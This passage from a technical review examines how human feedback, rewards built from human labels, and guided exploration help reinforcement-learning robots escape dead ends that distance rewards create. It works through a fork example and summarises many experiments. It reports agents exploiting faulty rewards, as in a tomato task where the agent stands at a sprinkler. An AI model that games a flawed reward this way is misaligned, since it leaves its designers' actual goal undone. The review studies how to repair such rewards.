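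Ten people used the method to teach a simulated cart to balance a pole and a simulated car to race. Both agents learned faster than they did with DDPG, the standard algorithm. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues also used a simulated teacher, a policy that a person had previously trained with the same method, and it taught pole balancing faster than the people did. A person also taught a small real robot to drive round a track using its camera. The camera showed where to go next, so the corrections kept the robot on a visible path and never had to send it in a direction that seemed to lead away from a goal.

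The second COACH stands for "convergent actor-critic by humans". MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, built it on the finding that people judge an action relative to what the learner usually does. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing forbidden cells. In the first two episodes, the dog walked through the forbidden cells, took a long way round, or took the best route. In the third, it always took the long way round. On a scale from −50 to 50, workers gave the first step of that third episode an average of +9.8 if the dog had previously walked through the forbidden cells, −18.3 if it had taken the same long route, and −10.8 if it had taken the best one.

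This pattern resembles the advantage, which is also relative to the current policy. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore put the person's feedback f where a policy-gradient method would use its estimated advantage:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The symbol π stands for the policy's probability of choosing action a in state s, and α for the size of the update to the weights θ. If f equals the true advantage under the current policy, training provably converges to a local optimum.

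That guarantee doesn't help in the fork. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, entering the detour has an advantage of −2.1 under the distance reward. A trainer who reported this number accurately would teach the robot to avoid the detour, just as PPO does. A trainer who cared only about arrival would report q(1 − p), or 0.05, which would encourage the detour only weakly. To get the robot through the detour quickly, the trainer has to praise it for entering even while it usually fails. Such praise reflects what the robot could achieve with practice, not its current advantage, so the proof doesn't cover it.

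One of the co-authors used this COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours involving a ball and a cylinder, and compared it with TAMER. People tend to praise less as a learner improves, and TAMER can treat this as disapproval. In one test with TAMER, the trainer praised the robot repeatedly in quick succession for staying still near the ball. When the trainer later praised the same behaviour only once, the predicted approval for it fell and the robot drove off. With COACH, which is an actor-critic method, any praise makes the action more likely.

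With another of the trainer's techniques, a person could in principle lead a robot round a wall, although the experiment had no wall. The trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and finally pressed a special button that credited a long stretch of past actions. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so a ten-second detour would take about 300 steps. The first of those steps would keep 97% of the credit with the special button, but almost none with the ordinary one.

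### Taking the controls

A person can also take over and drive the robot instead of judging or correcting its actions. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) describes a version of this called PVP4Real, which needs no reward function. When the person intervenes, the program records both the person's action and the one the robot would have taken. A value network learns to assign +1 to the person's action and −1 to the robot's, and then spreads these values to earlier steps. The policy learns to choose high-value actions and to imitate the person.

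In the fork, a takeover at the junction would show the robot which branch to enter, and takeovers along the detour would show it what to do where it usually fails. Takeover could therefore raise both p and q. It also gets the robot to the goal during training, whereas approving only the first turn does not.

Peng and colleagues used PVP4Real to train a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot to follow a person, and to train a robot to drive along a corridor using camera images. In the corridor, the robot trained with PVP4Real passed fixed obstacles in 85% of 20 trials and walking people in 90%. A robot that only imitated a similar amount of human driving managed 50% and 45%, and tended to get stuck in unfamiliar situations, such as facing a wall. The PVP4Real robot also learned how to recover, because the person supervising it could turn it round during training.

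However, recovering from a bad position is easier than learning a detour. The corridor led straight ahead, so the robot never had to leave the direct path to its goal. Peng and colleagues leave long-distance navigation to a goal for future work.

### Combining feedback with a reward

The methods so far ignore any distance reward. *DQN-TAMER*, by contrast, combines human feedback with a reward from the task. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, train one network to estimate the future reward Q and another to predict the person's feedback H. The agent picks the action that maximises

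$$\alpha_q\,Q(s,a) + \alpha_h\,H(s,a)$$

Both weights start at 1, but α_h shrinks by 0.01% at every step, so the person's influence gradually fades.

Suppose the robot at the fork has learned accurate estimates under the distance reward, which are −2 for the dead end and 8q − 7 for the detour. The person gives −1 for the dead end and +1 for the detour. With α_q = 1, the robot prefers the detour when

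$$2\alpha_h > 5 - 8q$$

At full weight, feedback lowers the required success rate on the detour from 62.5% to 37.5%. If the robot never completed the detour, the weight on the person's feedback would have to exceed 2.5 to make the robot attempt it. Correct feedback of a fixed size can therefore be too small to outweigh the distance reward.

Arakawa and colleagues tested the opposite situation, in which the reward was correct but the feedback could mislead. Their agent had to cross an eight-by-eight maze with a sparse reward and a small penalty for each step. A program gave positive feedback for any move that reduced the distance to the goal, counted along rows and columns and ignoring walls, so the first steps of a detour would get negative feedback. Over 30 runs, the combined method still learned faster than the alternatives, even when feedback stopped after 30 episodes. This is evidence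 that feedback can speed up learning, but not that it can overcome a misleading reward. In a separate demonstration, a small car in a physical maze learned from a person's facial expressions, with a smile counting as approval.

A simulated judge that uses shortest-path distance would approve every step of a detour. *Asking Less, Adapting Better* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a judge to improve robots that follow written instructions in unfamiliar buildings. Its method, FETA, selects runs in which the robot's confidence varied widely and asks the judge whether one action helped. Training makes the policy more decisive at that point if the answer is yes, and otherwise spreads probability over the alternatives without indicating which is right. One navigation model's success rate rose from 47% to 68% on one set of unfamiliar indoor scenes.

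To check whether people would agree with the program, Wang and colleagues asked three people to judge a total of 90 actions. Their judgments matched the program's on 78.9% of them. The judges saw the instruction and images from the robot's run, but no map. The researchers did not measure agreement on detours separately. Knowing the layout matters most on detours, so a program with access to shortest paths may judge them much better than a person watching through the robot's camera. With a real robot, FETA raised the number of successful runs from 8 to 11 out of 20 in an office and from 6 to 8 out of 20 in a laboratory.

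ICoPro gives corrections a more lasting role than *DQN-TAMER* does. In Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards*, the person watches a short stretch of behaviour, picks a state s and names a better action a*. The method then trains its value estimates with a margin loss:

$$L = \max_a\left[Q(s,a)+\ell(a^*,a)\right]-Q(s,a^*)$$

The term ℓ is zero for the corrected action and a fixed margin C for every other action, so the loss is zero only when the corrected action's estimate exceeds every other action's by at least C. Each round of training has three phases: collecting runs and corrections, learning from the corrections alone, and then learning from the flawed reward and the corrections together.

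If the robot at the fork never completes the detour, its estimates under the distance reward are −7 for the detour and −2 for the dead end. With C = 1, a correction towards the detour produces a margin loss of 6. This loss pushes the detour's estimate up and the dead end's down, while training on the reward pulls them back towards −7 and −2. In a simplified version that weights the two estimates' squared errors equally and the margin loss by λ, the detour's estimate minus the dead end's changes from −5 to −5 + λ, so the detour has the higher estimate if λ is greater than 5.

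In ICoPro, people label at most 1% of the steps, but the algorithm uses batches of labelled examples as large as its batches of ordinary experience, so each label has a large influence on training. In states without a label, the algorithm also trains the agent towards the action the agent currently estimates is best. This makes learning more stable, but it could reinforce the habit of pressing against a wall if nobody has corrected the robot there.

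In the Atari game Boxing, training on the reward alone gave an average score of 2, while ICoPro reached 62. ICoPro's corrections came from an agent that scored 66 after learning from the same reward with the same basic algorithm. The reward was therefore good enough to teach the game, and the corrections seem to have sped up learning rather than fixed a bad reward.

The test with human labels is better evidence that feedback can repair a reward. In a simulated highway task, the reward penalised only crashes. With corrections from people as well, the car learned to overtake at high speed, which Jiang and colleagues could never achieve with that reward alone. It crashed in 22% of episodes, compared with 41% for an agent that learned only from the corrections. The reward and the corrections complemented each other, but the highway task does not require a driver to turn away from the destination,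 so it does not test whether feedback removes the local optima that distance-to-goal rewards create.

### What the experiments tested

The table shows who supplied the feedback, how much they gave, and whether it had to compete with a reward.

| Method | Source of feedback | Amount | Reward used in training | Dead end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER on Nexi (Knox and colleagues) | One author | 5 to 27 minutes per behaviour | None | No |
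| TAMER with planning (Knox and Stone) | Online workers | Up to 450 steps per trainer | None | Only after training, in the blocked-route test |
| Corrective COACH (Pérez-Dattari and colleagues) | Ten people; a program; one person for the real robot | About 75 minutes for the best racing policy | None | No |
| Actor-critic COACH (MacGlashan and colleagues) | One author | Under 2 minutes per behaviour | None | No |
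| PVP4Real (Peng and colleagues) | People for real robots; a program in simulation | About 7 minutes of supervision per task | None | No |
| DQN-TAMER (Arakawa and colleagues) | A program; one person for the car | 30 episodes in the test where feedback stopped | Sparse reward with a step cost | Maze with walls, but no test of a long detour |
| FETA (Wang and colleagues) | A program | About 2,500 judgements on the unfamiliar scenes | None | No separate test |
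| ICoPro (Jiang and colleagues) | A program; people in a smaller study | 1,500 simulated labels for driving; 500 labels in the human study | Flawed driving or game reward | No |

None of these experiments tested human feedback against a distance reward in a layout where following that reward leads to a dead end. Most show that people can teach a behaviour quickly when no reward conflicts with their feedback.

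### When the feedback stops

Bahrpeyma classifies TAMER as a replacement for the reward and the actor-critic COACH as guidance that acts on the gradient. In both cases, the policy stays as it is once the trainer leaves and training ends, so a robot that has learned the detour will keep taking it. The distance reward affects the policy only if someone resumes training with it or if it was part of the training all along.

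Suppose the robot receives the distance reward at the end of each episode, so that reaching the goal scores highest. If feedback has raised its success rate on the detour above 62.5%, the distance reward favours the detour and the robot no longer needs help. If its success rate stays at 50%, a robot using *DQN-TAMER* will return to the dead end once the weight on the person's feedback falls below 0.5, after about 6,900 steps.

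A robot below the threshold can still recover if it keeps practising. In the simple model where the robot learns p and q at the same rate, feedback that raised p to 0.7 would be enough even if q were still zero, because their sum would exceed 0.625. On a real 13-step detour, q would rise much more slowly at first because the robot would rarely succeed. The trainer might have to keep the robot on the detour for a long time, or help with the later steps as well. The same applies when a person gives directions only to help the robot collect useful experience.

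The outcome is different if the reward is wrong, as in the fork with 20-step episodes and a distance penalty at every step. Once the feedback stops, further training will push the robot back towards the dead end, even if it always completes the detour by then. ICoPro can delay or prevent this by continuing to train on old corrections, as long as they outweigh the reward. Otherwise, someone has to change the reward.

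## Human feedback that changes the reward function

Once a trainer leaves, further training under a reward that favours the dead end can undo what the robot has learned. Several methods therefore put people's feedback into the reward itself. They keep the designer's reward and add a correction g, which a neural network learns from people's judgements:

$$r_{\text{new}}(s,a,s') = r_{\text{given}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

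The robot trains on the sum of the original reward and a correction based on human feedback, so the correction still applies after the person stops giving feedback. The correction usually has to change which policy is best, which potential-based shaping can't do by design. ICoPro leaves the flawed reward as it is and applies people's corrections to the value estimates instead.

Keeping the given reward should reduce the number of labels needed when most of it is right, as with a straight-line distance reward in a mostly open building. A network that learned a reward from scratch would also need labels to learn that being near the goal is usually good.

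### How large a correction the fork needs

If the robot in the fork example receives the distance reward at the end of each episode and completes the detour one time in ten (q = 0.1), the detour is worth −6.2 on average and the dead end −2, as before. A person can add a penalty at the dead end, but training makes the detour more common only if the penalty exceeds 4.2. With a penalty of 3, the robot still goes to the dead end and receives a lower reward.

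Real buildings also have more than one dead end. Suppose a third branch stops at distance 3, where the robot earns −3. Any penalty above 1 on the original dead end makes the third branch better, so the robot can move there, and the person then has to penalise that branch too, by more than 3.2. If the robot can also stop at the fork, it earns −5 there, so the fork needs its own penalty. At this success rate, every stopping place less than 6.2 from the goal is better for the robot than the detour.

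A bonus of more than 4.2 for entering the detour would make that more rewarding than staying at any of these places. The robot should receive the bonus only once per episode, to avoid loops like the bicycle's. Anyone can see that a robot pressing against a wall is doing badly, but to give this bonus, a person has to know which way leads to the goal.

### Marking what went wrong

Most earlier work assumed that people's feedback agrees with the reward. Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, studied feedback that contradicts it. Their method, ITERS, trains an agent for 10,000 or 20,000 steps and then shows the user its ten best runs according to the current reward. The user looks through these runs, marks the start and end of any unwanted stretch, and can explain what was wrong with it. Training then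 resumes with the reward

$$r_t = R_{\text{env}}(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\,n_t$$

where n is a network's prediction of how many times the user has marked behaviour like the agent's last few steps, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The cycle repeats until the user is satisfied or a limit is reached.

The explanations save the user work because the program uses them to turn each marked stretch into 10,000 similar examples. A user can point to one feature of the situation, to the actions, or to a simple rule such as "more than five orders in a week". The program keeps whatever the explanation mentions and randomises the rest.

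Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS on three tasks, only one of which involves reaching a place. In an open five-by-five grid, the agent earned 1 for reaching the goal, lost 1 for each step forward and lost nothing for turning. Going from corner to corner takes eight steps and earns −7, while turning on the spot earns 0, so the agent kept turning. A simulated user marked stretches of four turns in a row. With λ at 0.1, an average of three marks was enough for the agent to match one trained on the true reward. Three were probably enough because, if the network predicts three marks, each turn loses 0.3, and 24 turns lose 7.2, more than the 7 lost on the longest direct trip.

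With a weight of 0.01 or 0.05, the agent did not reach that level within 50 rounds of training. With a weight of 0.2, it learned more slowly than with 0.1, and Gajcin and colleagues suspect that strong penalties also discouraged good behaviour.

The other tasks were driving on a motorway without too many lane changes, which took about 123 marks, and ordering stock without too many deliveries, which took about four marks. A program supplied every mark, and Gajcin and colleagues left a study with human participants for future work.

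In the grid, the agent had one unwanted behaviour and no walls to get round. The fork is harder for ITERS because marking one dead end gives no information about the next. The user could help by explaining the mark with a rule such as "the position has not changed for five steps". The penalty would then cover every dead end, including those the robot has not yet visited, and would grow the longer the robot stood still. The robot could still avoid the penalty by moving back and forth in front of the wall. If a completed detour appears among the ten best runs, the user can approve of it only by leaving it unmarked.

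### Learning a correction from preferences

A preference can favour a good run as well as count against a bad one. To turn preferences into a reward, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers run τ₁ to run τ₂ depends on the difference between their returns R:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left[R(\tau_1)-R(\tau_2)\right]}}$$

Equal returns give a 50% chance, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the correction so that the new reward predicts the recorded choices as well as possible.

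Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) learn the correction this way in *Residual Reward Models*. The correction network takes the state, the action and the value of the given reward as input. Its last layer keeps the correction between −1 and 1 at each step, and the method scales down given rewards that vary too widely for a correction of that size to matter. Without that scaling, the robot in the fork would need penalties on at least five steps in the dead end to make up the gap of 4.2.

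None of their experiments involved navigation. In simulation, a robot arm pressed a button, swept a puck into a hole, and opened and unlocked doors, and two legged robots learned to walk. The arm tasks are relevant because their given reward was often a distance reward, which penalized the distances from hand to object and from object to target. A program that knew the true reward supplied the preferences: 5,000 for most arm tasks, 10,000 for the puck, and 500 or 1,000 for walking. In tests on two arm tasks, agents trained only on the given reward succeeded at most 60% of the time, and the correction raised this to 100%. Across the tasks, the method also learned faster than PEBBLE, which learns a whole reward from preferences.

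Five volunteers made 400 comparisons while a simulated arm learned to open a window. The corrected reward again led to faster learning and more success than PEBBLE. The screen showed each clip's true score as a hint, yet in some comparisons most volunteers chose the lower-scoring clip, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy. Cao and colleagues also trained policies in simulation, using preferences from a program, and moved them to a real arm. After 800,000 training steps, the arm picked up a block and brought it to a target in 95% of trials with the corrected reward and 0% with PEBBLE. For pushing a block, the success rates were closer, at 95% and 90%.

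Cao and colleagues reversed the distance reward in the button task, so that the arm earned more for staying away from the button. An agent trained on the reversed reward alone learned nothing useful, but with the correction it reached 100% success. On the door-unlocking task, the method also learned despite a reversed reward, though more slowly than PEBBLE.

However, a reversed reward is wrong in the same way everywhere. Because the correction network takes the given reward as input, it can learn one rule, that a higher value is worse, and apply it in every state. No such rule exists in the fork, where straight-line distance misleads the robot on the first part of the detour but not on the last. The preferences were also more informative than they would be in the fork, because the true reward in these tasks rises gradually as the arm makes progress. Even two failed attempts therefore usually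 differ in score.

### What comparisons between stuck runs reveal

Suppose the robot in the fork now enters the detour only one time in twenty (p = 0.05) and still completes it one time in ten. Then 95% of its runs end in the dead end, 4.5% fail on the detour, and 0.5% reach the goal. If a program picks pairs of runs at random, the pairs divide as follows.

| Runs in the pair | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
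| Both end in the dead end | 90.3% |
| One ends in the dead end, one fails on the detour | 8.6% |
| Both fail on the detour | 0.2% |
| At least one reaches the goal | 1.0% |

About four of 400 comparisons would include a completed detour. In most of the rest, a person would choose between two trips to the same wall. From these choices, the robot might learn to drive to the wall more smoothly, but it would learn nothing about the route to the goal.

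In the 8.6%, which run a person prefers depends on what they know. Someone who judges by the final distance will prefer the run that ended in the dead end, which reinforces the robot's mistake. Someone who only cares about arrival has no reason to prefer either run, because neither reached the goal. Only someone who recognises the detour as the right way will prefer the run that failed on it.

### Comparing with a reference policy

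Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, choose pairs by a fixed rule instead of at random. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, requires a *reference policy*, an existing way of doing the task that may be far from the best. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward, collects runs from both policies, and asks for a preference between each run of the trained policy and each run of the reference policy. It then learns a new reward correction from all the preferences collected so far.

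The method also uses a special loss. If the given reward ranks a pair wrongly, there are two ways to fix the ranking: raise the reward of the preferred run or lower the reward of the other. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour lowering, because many known failures come from rewards that overrate some shortcut. They divide the pairs into D⁺, which the given reward ranks as the person does, and D⁻, which it does not. Leaving ties aside, the loss is

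$$\mathcal L(g) = \mathcal L_{\text{pref}} + \frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\left[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\right] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2$$

where g(τ) is the total discounted correction over a run. The term L_pref is the usual penalty for predicting preferences badly under the Bradley–Terry model. The sum over D⁺ discourages any change to pairs that the reward already ranks correctly. The sum over D⁻ discourages changes to the preferred run, so most of the correction falls on the run that the person rejected. The two weights shrink as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, which lets later rounds raise rewards too if the preferences call for it.

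In the fork, the loss corrects the reward properly if the person knows the route. Suppose the reference policy enters the detour and fails, and the person prefers its run to one that ended in the dead end. The given reward is −7 for the detour run and −2 for the dead-end run, so the correction has to lower the dead end's reward by more than 5 to agree with the person. This is more than the required 4.2, so training then favours the detour, unless there is another dead end at distance 3. If there is, the robot goes there next, and the following round can lower that dead end's reward too.

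Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues analyse a similar case with n options, where the given reward wrongly ranks a bad option first and the best option second. One comparison with the reference policy removes the bad option and leaves the best one ranked first, while random comparisons need n/2 on average. This advantage depends on the best option being ranked second. In the fork, every dead end that scores above the detour adds at least one more round.

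#### Four tasks with faulty rewards

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks.

| Task | Fault in the given reward | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting lockdown rules in a pandemic | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Imitates governments' real decisions | 6,241 |
| Dosing insulin | Puts the cost of treatment before health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
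| Merging onto a motorway | Rewards average speed, so cars block the slip road | Imitates a few runs of a model of human driving | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Counts tomatoes as watered when the agent stands at a sprinkler | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

Only the tomato task involves navigation. A program generated all the preferences from the true reward, with some randomness, because that many expert labels would have cost too much. At ten seconds per comparison, one round would take a person an hour for the tomato task and 17 hours for the pandemic task.

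With the allowed number of labels, reward repair matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks, averaged over three training runs. The alternatives included learning a reward from preferences alone, using a residual reward model, and training on the given reward while staying close to the reference policy. After two rounds, reward repair was clearly ahead on every task except merging. It also ended up performing better than the reference policy on every task, and in further tests it worked even when the reference policy had random weights.

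#### Stuck beside the sprinkler

The residual reward model did poorly on the tomato task, in a way that resembles the fork. The agent first learned to go to the sprinkler, where it earned undeserved reward, so all its runs led to that part of the grid. Three tomatoes lay on the way, and the simulated judge preferred runs that passed more of them. The correction raised the reward for those tomatoes, so the agent kept returning to them and never explored the tomatoes in the top half of the grid. Further comparisons repeated the process because they only involved the same region.

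Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that Cao and colleagues had better results because their given rewards already led the arm towards real progress. This seems right, and it means that human feedback may work less well at the fork, where the given reward leads the robot away from the only route.

The reference policy helped because it visited other tomatoes, so the comparisons covered behaviour that the agent's own runs never included. But it also needed the special loss. With the ordinary preference loss, the correction raised the reward for the few tomatoes the reference policy watered, and the agent copied those visits without exploring further.

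On the tomato task, whether the agent exploited the faulty reward also depended on its starting policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues began each round of training on the other three tasks from the reference policy's weights. On the tomato task, an agent that started from those weights did not exploit the sprinkler at all, even with the same faulty reward, so they used random starting weights instead.

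### Why a repaired reward may not free the robot

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a theoretical analysis of policy-gradient training, distinguishes two ways that overrating a bad result can do harm. If the bad result scores higher than the best one, training can end at the wrong optimum. If it scores below the best result but above the policy's current average, the policy can stall near it even though the reward ranks the two results correctly. The fork with the distance reward at the end of the episode fits the second case. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the dead end's reward of −2 lies between the average of −4.1 and the goal's reward of 1.

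A correction large enough to fix a wrong optimum may still be far too small to prevent stalling. In the fork with 20-step episodes and a distance penalty after every step, the total penalty is 43 for the dead end and 65 for a completed detour. A failed detour, which stays at distance 7 until the end, has a total penalty of 136. The table shows what happens as a person adds a penalty for ending in the dead end.

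| Added penalty | Total cost of the dead end | Success rate at which the detour breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | None |
| 23 | 66 | 99% |
| 50 | 93 | 61% |
| 86 | 129 | 10% |

A penalty of 23 corrects the reward so that the best policy goes to the goal. But a robot that completes the detour only one time in ten would still learn to avoid the detour. The penalty has to be nearly four times as large to change that robot's behaviour.

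Well before that point, fitting preferences between complete successes and dead ends no longer requires a larger correction. Once a completed detour scores 3 more than the dead end, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that a person will prefer the detour 95% of the time. In the fork with the reward at the end, the difference is 3 from the start. Reward repair therefore places such a pair in D⁺, where its loss is designed to discourage any change. Unanimous labels could still widen the gap, since the model predicts that 5% of them will go the other way.

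The successful experiments also don't show that a corrected reward frees a stuck robot. Gajcin and colleagues, Cao and colleagues, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues all trained an agent directly on the true reward and used its performance as the standard to match. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also checked that such agents came close to the best achievable return. All three groups therefore chose tasks that an agent could learn once it had the true reward. A robot that gets stuck even with the true reward would be a poor standard, so these experiments provide little evidence about that case.

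The theory has a similar gap. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the learned policy stops changing from round to round, it does at least as well as the reference policy. The proof assumes that preferences are consistent and that training finds the best policy for each corrected reward. They acknowledge that training may not find it in practice, and it doesn't when it gets stuck in a local optimum. Even if both assumptions hold, the proof doesn't guarantee that the learned policy will be better than the reference policy. In one of their small examples, the method settles on an option that beats the reference policy but never finds the best one.

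Some researchers have collected human judgements for robot navigation itself, but about short movements. *HALO* (2025) learns a reward from people's answers to questions about the robot's camera view, such as whether the robot can turn left or is in danger. This reward does not depend on the goal, so it scores a clear path into a dead end as highly as a clear path into the detour. For *CHOP* (2026), people compared short paths past obstacles. Training on their choices made three existing navigation models safer and closer to what people preferred, but the test did not include getting out of a dead end.

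### Correcting a planner in words

The clearest success against local minima of distance comes from planning, not reinforcement learning. *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback* (Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues, 2022) used a planner that repeatedly simulates possible movements up to 30 steps ahead and picks the one with the lowest cost. The cost was the straight-line distance to the goal, plus terms for avoiding collisions and staying within the robot's limits. In simulated scenes with two household objects, the planner got stuck in 6.4% of cases. Reaching the goal in those cases required several steps that increased the distance cost, and the planner's simulations were too short to show that these steps led to the goal.

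A person could then type a sentence such as "go to the left of the bottle". A neural network used the sentence and an overhead image of the scene to produce a new cost map and a mask that marked a path. For a lasting constraint, such as staying away from an object, the system added the new cost to the old ones. For an intermediate destination, it switched off the distance cost until the robot had nearly arrived there, so the correction did not have to outweigh that cost, as a penalty or bonus in the fork must.

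The network learned these maps partly from successful paths. Sharma and colleagues gave each point on a successful path a cost equal to its remaining distance along the path, and gave all other points a fixed high cost. A sentence of feedback thus temporarily replaced straight-line distance with something close to shortest-path distance.

| Method | Success in scenes where the planner had failed | Success in all test scenes |
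|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 0% | 94% |
| One correction | 81% | 98% |
| Two corrections | 93% | 99% |
| No goal coordinates, only a sentence | 29% | 65% |

This is direct evidence that a person can get a robot out of a local minimum. But the planner could already follow almost any path once its costs favoured that path. At the fork, a sentence makes the robot enter the detour, and the robot is likely to complete it on the first attempt. A robot that learns by reinforcement still has to practise the detour and may start with almost no chance of completing it. The correction also changed the plan, not a policy, so the robot would need the sentence again if it met the same obstacle.

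The system was weakest on long paths. Sharma and colleagues tested it in scenes that the planner could solve, giving the robot its destination only as a sentence. Instructions to go to the left of an object succeeded 82% of the time on short paths and 12% on long ones, and instructions to go to the right succeeded 92% and 17% of the time. Instructions to go behind an object succeeded only 20% of the time overall, while plain directions such as "go left" always worked. Most failures came from broken paths in the mask or from errors of a few pixels in the cost map. When two identical objects were in view, the network drew a path to each. Sharma and colleagues recommend giving several simple corrections in sequence. This keeps each path short, but the person has to work out the detour and stay with the robot until it is through.

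## Human feedback that guides exploration

A reward that includes people's judgements also includes their mistakes. If a person wrongly marks the dead end as progress, training reinforces going there for as long as the mark stays in the reward. Some researchers therefore use feedback only to decide where the robot explores. The policy then learns from the resulting experience without the feedback, either from a sparse reward or by treating the places the robot reached as goals.

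### Why guidance suits a sparse reward

On average, a sparse reward never discourages the detour at the fork, but an untrained robot hardly ever completes it. Guidance helps by leading the robot into the detour more often, which gives it more practice.

Suppose the guidance stops when the robot completes the detour 10% of the time. Further training with the sparse reward still makes the detour more common, but with the distance reward given at the end of each episode, the robot goes back to the dead end because its completion rate is far below the 62.5% threshold.

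Most of the methods below avoid this conflict by training the policy without a distance reward. Their successes show that human guidance can replace a distance reward, but not that it can overcome one the policy is still trained on.

### How Human Guided Exploration works

*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) introduced Human Guided Exploration, or HuGE. Torne told MIT News that a robot trained directly on a reward learned from people's answers would take that reward "too seriously", so HuGE uses the answers only to suggest areas to explore. The method repeats four steps.

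The method first shows a person two situations the robot has reached, together with the goal. The person clicks on the one closer to the goal or skips the question. If nobody answers within 30 seconds, training continues without new labels.

A neural network then turns the comparisons into an estimated distance f(s, g) from each state s to the goal g. It uses the Bradley–Terry model again, applied to single states instead of whole runs, with −f(s, g) in place of the return. The model uses only differences in f, so the estimate has no unit.

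In the third step, the algorithm picks a state b to return to, called a breadcrumb, from the set D of states the robot has visited:

$$P(b) = \frac{e^{-\alpha f(b,g)}}{\sum_{s\in D}e^{-\alpha f(s,g)}}$$

The number α sets how much the ranking influences which visited state the algorithm picks as the breadcrumb. When α is zero, every visited state is equally likely to be picked. The robot then heads for the breadcrumb using its current policy. When it arrives, gets stuck or runs out of time, it takes a series of random actions, which may carry it somewhere new.

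Finally, the policy learns from the recorded runs by hindsight relabelling. If the robot took action a_t in state s_t and was in state s_{t+h} some steps later, the algorithm treats a_t as the right action for getting from the first state to the second. Training increases the sum of

$$\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t,\, s_{t+h})$$

over all such pairs. This formula contains neither a reward nor a human label. The finished policy takes a destination as input, so the user can give it the real goal.

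#### The fork with breadcrumbs

Suppose the robot in the fork has four possible moves at each of the detour's 14 steps, and any wrong move ends the attempt. If it acts at random from the start, it completes the detour about once in 268 million episodes. If it can reliably return to the furthest point it has reached and act at random from there, it gets at least one step further every four episodes on average, so it needs an average of at most about 56 episodes to reach the goal. Most of the time saved comes from returning to a known place, and the comparisons are used to choose that place.

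Suppose a person judges by straight-line distance and says the dead end is closer than a point on the detour, so the dead end's estimated distance is lower by 3. If these were the only two states the robot had visited and α were 1, the robot would still return to the detour in about 5% of episodes. The mistake would slow the robot down, but each visit to the detour would add useful training data. If the same estimates were used as the reward, the robot would earn 3 more at the dead end than at the point on the detour, and training would steer it towards the dead end.

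However, the protection depends on α. With α = 3, the robot would return to the detour only once in about 8,100 episodes. Torne and colleagues write that policy learning still converges to the best solution when feedback is wrong or absent, but that requires exploration to eventually reach the goal, which could take far too long in a large building.

Relabelling also copies whatever the robot did, including pointless moves. HuGE therefore deletes steps that changed nothing, such as pushing against a wall the robot was already touching. In a test without this deletion, the robot still reached the goal but learned much more slowly.

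### Four rooms and a maze

Two of the six simulated tasks in the HuGE paper involve navigation. In the first, the robot starts in the bottom-right room of four and has to reach the top-right room, but the only route goes through the other two. The second is a larger maze with episodes of 250 steps instead of 50. In both, the robot receives its coordinates but not the positions of the walls.

A program supplied the comparisons in these tests. The table shows each method's distance to the goal after training, averaged over four runs, in each task's own units.

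| Method | Four rooms | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| HuGE | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| PPO with a distance reward | 0.05 | 0.0 |
| PPO with a sparse reward | 1.45 | 30.4 |
| PPO with a reward learned from comparisons | 0.48 | 18.5 |
| Dynamical distances, with the judge choosing the place to aim for | 0.45 | 8.5 |
| Relabelling without guided exploration | 1.15 | 29.6 |
| Returning to the least-visited places | 0.13 | Not tested |

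Torne and colleagues count both HuGE and PPO with the distance reward as having solved the two tasks, so the distance reward had no failure for HuGE to correct on either layout.

The distance was probably measured along the route through the rooms, which would explain this result even though the goal in the first task lies just behind a wall. The start is about 1.6 units from the goal, and the centres of neighbouring rooms are about 0.5 apart, so three moves from room to room add up to roughly 1.5. A straight line through the wall would be much shorter. The paper also mentions that the reward changes abruptly across that wall, which would not happen with straight-line distance. Both PPO and the program that made the comparisons therefore had the benefit of something like shortest-path distance.

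The table is more informative about how to use comparisons. When the same kind of program answered the comparison questions, HuGE solved both tasks, while PPO with a reward learned from comparisons solved neither. The two methods also train their policies differently, so separating feedback from policy learning may not account for the whole difference.

Learning a ranking also took fewer labels than asking the judge to choose each place to aim for. In the four rooms, it needed 40% fewer labels when the judge gave feedback every 15 or 100 episodes, and 59% fewer when the judge gave it every 500. Direct choice failed in two of four runs with feedback every 100 episodes and in three of four with feedback every 500. A network trained to rank places can keep supplying new ones to aim for between rounds of feedback, whereas a single chosen place is soon out of date.

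### Labels from people and labels with errors

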